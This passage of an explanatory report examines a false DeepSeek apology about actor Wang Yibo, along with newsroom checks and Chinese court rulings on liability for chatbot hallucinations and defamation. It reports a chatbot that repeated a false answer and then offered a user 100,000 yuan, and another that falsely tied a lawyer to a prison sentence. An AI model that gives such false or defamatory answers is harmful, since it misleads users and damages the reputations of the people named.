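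Every group in the experiment saw some kind of label, so the results can't show whether a label is better than none. The labels were also attached to fact-checks about health, whereas a label on the apology would have marked the suspect text itself. Studies of labels on posts themselves have found conflicting evidence about whether they help readers separate true claims from false ones.

Labels still help professionals who know how to use them. An editor who sees one on a supposed company statement has good reason to look for the original. Labels are much less useful against people who intend to deceive. In November 2026, more than a year after the measures took effect, China's police published ten cases of AI-generated rumours from that year. *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (Global Times, 2026) describes one of them, a fabricated video of a glass-bottomed bridge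 collapsing at the Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon, which caused public panic. The labelling duty did not prevent the panic, whether because the label was missing or because viewers ignored it.

### The shortest sufficient check

Looking for the statement on DeepSeek's website and its three official accounts would have been enough to check the apology text. That should take about five minutes. An outlet that doesn't find the statement there should not report that DeepSeek has apologised.

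Being unable to confirm the apology was enough reason for a newsroom to hold the story, even without proof that it was fake. The apology could still have been in a deleted post or a private letter, but that possibility called for more reporting before publication. In another ten minutes, an editor could have searched for the first poster and compared the case number with the court's announcement. Messages to DeepSeek and the court would have taken a few minutes to write and perhaps a day to answer, and delaying a story about an apology to an actor would have harmed nobody.

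## Is a company bound by, or liable for, what its chatbot says?

The false reports of July 2025 treated a chatbot's words as DeepSeek's own. Whether a court would do the same depends on the kind of claim. A user might try to hold the company to a promise in the chatbot's output. A person defamed by the output might sue the company or whoever posted or printed it. Chinese courts have since ruled on all three kinds of claim, though apparently not in a case about the apology text.

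### Can a chatbot bind its company?

In civil law, a company binds itself by a declaration of intent, a statement meant to have legal effect, such as a promise to pay. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes, decided whether a chatbot had made such a declaration on its developer's behalf. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* described the ruling as the first in China to find a developer not legally responsible for a hallucination.

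On 29 June 2025, the day before the court in Beijing announced the verdict against Li Aiqing, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. According to 宋 and 吴 (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, the chatbot gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated the error and offered 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. After he pasted in information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, for 9,999 yuan. 宋 and 吴 refer to the developer only as a technology company.

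The court dismissed the claim. It reasoned that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot declare an intent of its own or act as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model as a tool to make or convey such a promise. Under ordinary social and business practice, the user had no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer, and nothing showed that the company had agreed to be bound by whatever the model produced.

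Neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026, but that is probably a mistake. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, cites a notice of 29 December 2025 in which the court announced that the judgment had already taken effect.

Much of the court's reasoning depends on the fact that the Hangzhou developer had not authorised its chatbot to make decisions on its behalf. If an online shop set up its chatbot to approve refunds of up to 200 yuan, the shop would be using the program to convey its own decision, and a customer could reasonably rely on the answer.

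An apology admits fault and expresses regret, but it can't be enforced unless it also promises something, which the DeepSeek text apparently did not. Wang's lawyers could have tried to use it as an admission, but it would have been poor evidence of what the chatbot had told other users. The offer of 3,000 yuan that another user reported in June is closer to the facts of the Hangzhou case, and a claim for it would probably have failed too. Another court could have ruled differently, since Chinese courts generally don't have to follow a ruling by another court of first instance.

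### The standard of fault

The Hangzhou user also argued that the false answer had made him miss a chance to apply to the university. To assess that claim, the court had to choose a standard of liability. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every care, whereas under the general rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code, a defendant pays only if it was at fault.

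The court applied the general rule because it regarded generative AI as a service, not a product. Such a service has no single defined use against which to test its quality. Its output is not usually dangerous in itself, and the provider cannot foresee or control it well enough to justify product liability. The court also thought that liability without fault might hold back the industry.

It then set out what a careful provider has to do:

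- strictly screen out content that the law prohibits;
- warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with a further warning when a question touches on major interests;
- use the accuracy measures that are common in the industry, such as basing answers on retrieved documents.

The court found no fault on the part of the developer, which had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and used retrieval. The user had not proved any loss either, and the court concluded that the false answer had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. CTILS notes that the court expected more from services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

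### The Baidu ruling

The second case concerned a false statement about a person. On 30 September 2024 a lawyer in Nanjing looked himself up on the search engine Baidu. Its AI answer displayed a photograph of him in a lawyer's robe, with text falsely stating that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion.

Accounts differ on where the error came from. A reprint from People's Court Daily, *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), says the AI invented the lawyer's prison sentence, which was not based on any real judgment. But Red Star News (2026), in *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权*, reports that the answer linked to a judgment with the lawyer's name in its title. Baidu told the appeal court that its system had matched his photograph to a source about someone with the same name.

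Baidu argued that it could not have foreseen the error, that the answer depended heavily on the wording of the query, and that the law should treat it as a neutral technology provider. The query was about how many years the lawyer had been sentenced to. The lawyer replied that he would hardly have typed that himself and had clicked on a phrase Baidu suggested.

The Nanjing Jiangbei New Area People's Court found Baidu liable for harming his reputation, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court dismissed Baidu's appeal. The courts reasoned that a traditional search engine gathers information, but this feature had produced content by combining the text and the photograph itself. Baidu therefore owed a higher duty to check the result. Baidu was not liable for the search suggestions, although some also hinted at a conviction.

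The lawyer had asked for more than 450,000 yuan. According to 法治网's *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), he also wanted an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months. He got a written apology, but he got no money because he had not proved his losses. Baidu had already deleted the answer.

Baidu missed the ten-day deadline for the apology, and the lawyer received it only after applying for enforcement, Red Star News reported on 22 September 2026. The apology is a real example of what the July text imitated, an AI company apologizing for falsely linking someone to a crime. Baidu expressed regret but also said that hallucinations were hard to avoid anywhere in the world at the time. It has applied for a retrial, and in September the lawyer did not yet know whether a court would grant one.

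### Why the two cases came out differently

Both courts required fault. The cases differ mainly in the harm claimed. The Hangzhou user complained of a missed opportunity and wasted effort. These are purely economic losses, so the court would not find a wrong unless the company had broken a duty of care. The Nanjing lawyer complained of damage to his reputation, which the Civil Code protects as a personal right, and falsely reporting a conviction next to someone's photograph damages their reputation almost by definition.

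Warnings are also less useful against defamation. A notice that answers may be wrong helps the user who reads it but does little for the person defamed, who may never have used the service and cannot stop others from believing the answer.

The rulings are in some tension over how much control providers have over their chatbots' output. The Hangzhou court thought they had too little to justify product liability, whereas the Nanjing courts held Baidu responsible because it did have control. In the People's Court Daily report, Xu Minchuan, a law scholar at Southeast University, offers a way to reconcile the rulings. Xu argues that a provider should foresee that questions about criminal records are risky, and should have filters, fact-checks and a quick correction process for them. A provider can take these precautions even if it can't predict any particular false sentence.

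### What would matter in a claim over the Wang rumour?

If DeepSeek's chatbot did tell users, without any known basis, that Wang was involved in the Li Aiqing case, the Baidu ruling suggests that he could have had a claim. He would have to produce such an answer, and someone other than him would have to have seen it. 程 (2026) argues in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* that a chatbot does not publish a statement by showing it only to the person it concerns, but that one other reader is enough.

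Articles 1195 to 1197 of the Civil Code protect a platform that merely carries other people's posts, provided it acts promptly once it knows of an infringement. DeepSeek might have claimed this protection by arguing that its chatbot was only repeating posts from the web. 程 would not extend the protection to chatbots. He treats their output as the provider's own act because their developers choose the data and design the model. This seems right for a claim that the model invented or rewrote, but less obviously right for an accurate quotation with a link to its source.

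A false answer to a neutral question about Wang would also count more heavily against DeepSeek than one given to a user who had pasted in the baseless rumour and asked for a text based on it. A court would probably ask whether anyone had reported the error, how quickly the company corrected it, and what checks it had for accusations of crime.

The apology text would be a weaker basis for a claim than an earlier false answer, because it cleared Wang even as it repeated the unfounded link. Damages might be small in either case. 徐 (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that providers should not pay for downstream harm from generated content. On that view, DeepSeek would not have to pay for harm caused by the spread of screenshots. 徐 would also replace court-ordered apologies with corrections sent to the users who saw the false content.

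### Should the standard be stricter?

Judge Xiao, who heads the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division, defended the fault standard in a comment printed with 宋 and 吴's report. Xiao wrote that an ordinary product has a fixed form and fairly stable risks, while a model responds to open-ended instructions and never produces quite the same output twice. Strict liability at this stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation, Xiao argued, whereas a fault standard lets courts raise the duty of care as the technology improves.

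Supporters of stricter duties argue from the viewpoint of the person harmed. The scholars 法治网 cites argue that the law should not simply tell the public to tolerate errors. For claims about crimes, they would require providers to use authoritative databases or check several sources against each other. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, 朱 (2026) would presume fault when a company, acting as a processor of personal information, infringes someone's rights, so the company would have to prove that it was careful. The ordinary fault rule would apply in other cases.

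The outcome of a case like Wang's could depend on who has to prove fault, because DeepSeek would hold the chat logs, the filters and the records of complaints. The American case that 程 describes shows how hard it can be to prove fault under an ordinary fault rule. A radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he faced accusations of embezzlement. The court dismissed the suit, partly because he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and partly because it found that nobody could reasonably read the output as a statement of fact.

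By contrast, the Regional Court of Munich in Germany found that Google could be liable for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* reports that the summaries had invented links between two publishers and fraudulent schemes.

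Stricter liability would give companies more reason to block people's names, as already happened in Nanjing. When Red Star News asked Baidu's chatbot about the lawyer in September 2026, the chatbot found no relevant information, though it could answer questions about other lawyers. The lawyer complained that the block also affected people who shared his name. A presumption of fault for accusations of crime therefore seems a better compromise than liability for every error.

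### The people who publish the output

Courts have been firmer with people who post a chatbot's text. *AI生成不是免责事由！* (Beijing Internet Court, 2026) describes a case in which the defendant asked an AI system for a video script about the death of a livestreamer. The system searched several articles and wrote a script saying the streamer's team had urged the streamer to keep working against medical advice. The defendant published it without naming or checking the sources. The streamer's agency sued, and the court ordered the defendant to apologize and pay some compensation.

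A court took the same position when it ruled in favor of the actor Yang Mi. According to 猛犸新闻's *律师：AI造谣杨幂恋情已违法 侵权者不能甩锅AI* (2026), the court held that whoever publishes AI-written content has a basic duty to check that it is true.

If someone passed off the apology as genuine, DeepSeek might have had a better claim than Wang, because the text presented the company as confessing to defamation. Companies, like individuals, have a right to reputation under Chinese law.

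News outlets have some extra protection under Article 1025 of the Civil Code. An outlet that reports in the public interest is generally not liable for harming someone's reputation unless it invents or distorts facts, uses insulting language, or fails to make reasonable checks on seriously false material from someone else. Article 1026 lists what courts should consider, including the source's credibility, whether the outlet investigated obviously disputable content, how time-sensitive the story was, how likely it was to harm a reputation, and how difficult and costly it was to check.

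Outlets that ran the apology from a screenshot would do badly on most of these points. The source was unknown, the story involved a crime, and DeepSeek's official accounts were easy to check. Harm to Wang is harder to show, since the false report said he had done nothing wrong. Article 1028 lets a person ask an outlet to correct or delete an inaccurate report that has harmed their reputation, even without a claim for damages.

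### Legal consequences of the episode

No lawsuit or penalty over the apology text seems to have become public by early December 2026. *公安部网安局公布10起使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (梁 and 郝, 2026) reports the police list of AI-made rumours from November 2026, but that list covers only 2026 and so would not include the apology text. The public-order law in force in July 2025 allowed police to detain people for up to ten days for spreading rumours, but only if they had deliberately disturbed public order, which a fan who mistook a chatbot's answer for a real apology would not have done.

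Wang has gone to court over other claims. 大象新闻's *王一博名誉维权案要求侵权方道歉 启动法律程序维护权益* (2026) reported that his agency's lawyers filed suit in June 2026 over insinuations about him by two Weibo accounts. They planned to have the court order the platform to disclose who ran the accounts, then sue those people by name. In August, 纵览新闻's *王一博两起维权案启动诉讼* (2026) reported that two of his reputation cases had reached litigation. By 17 November his side had listed 23 accounts, and its action against them ranged from gathering evidence to suing, according to 猛犸新闻's *王一博方公示23个跨平台侵权账号* (2026).

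None of these reports mentions the apology text. Since it took Wang's side, his lawyers had little reason to pursue whoever first posted it.
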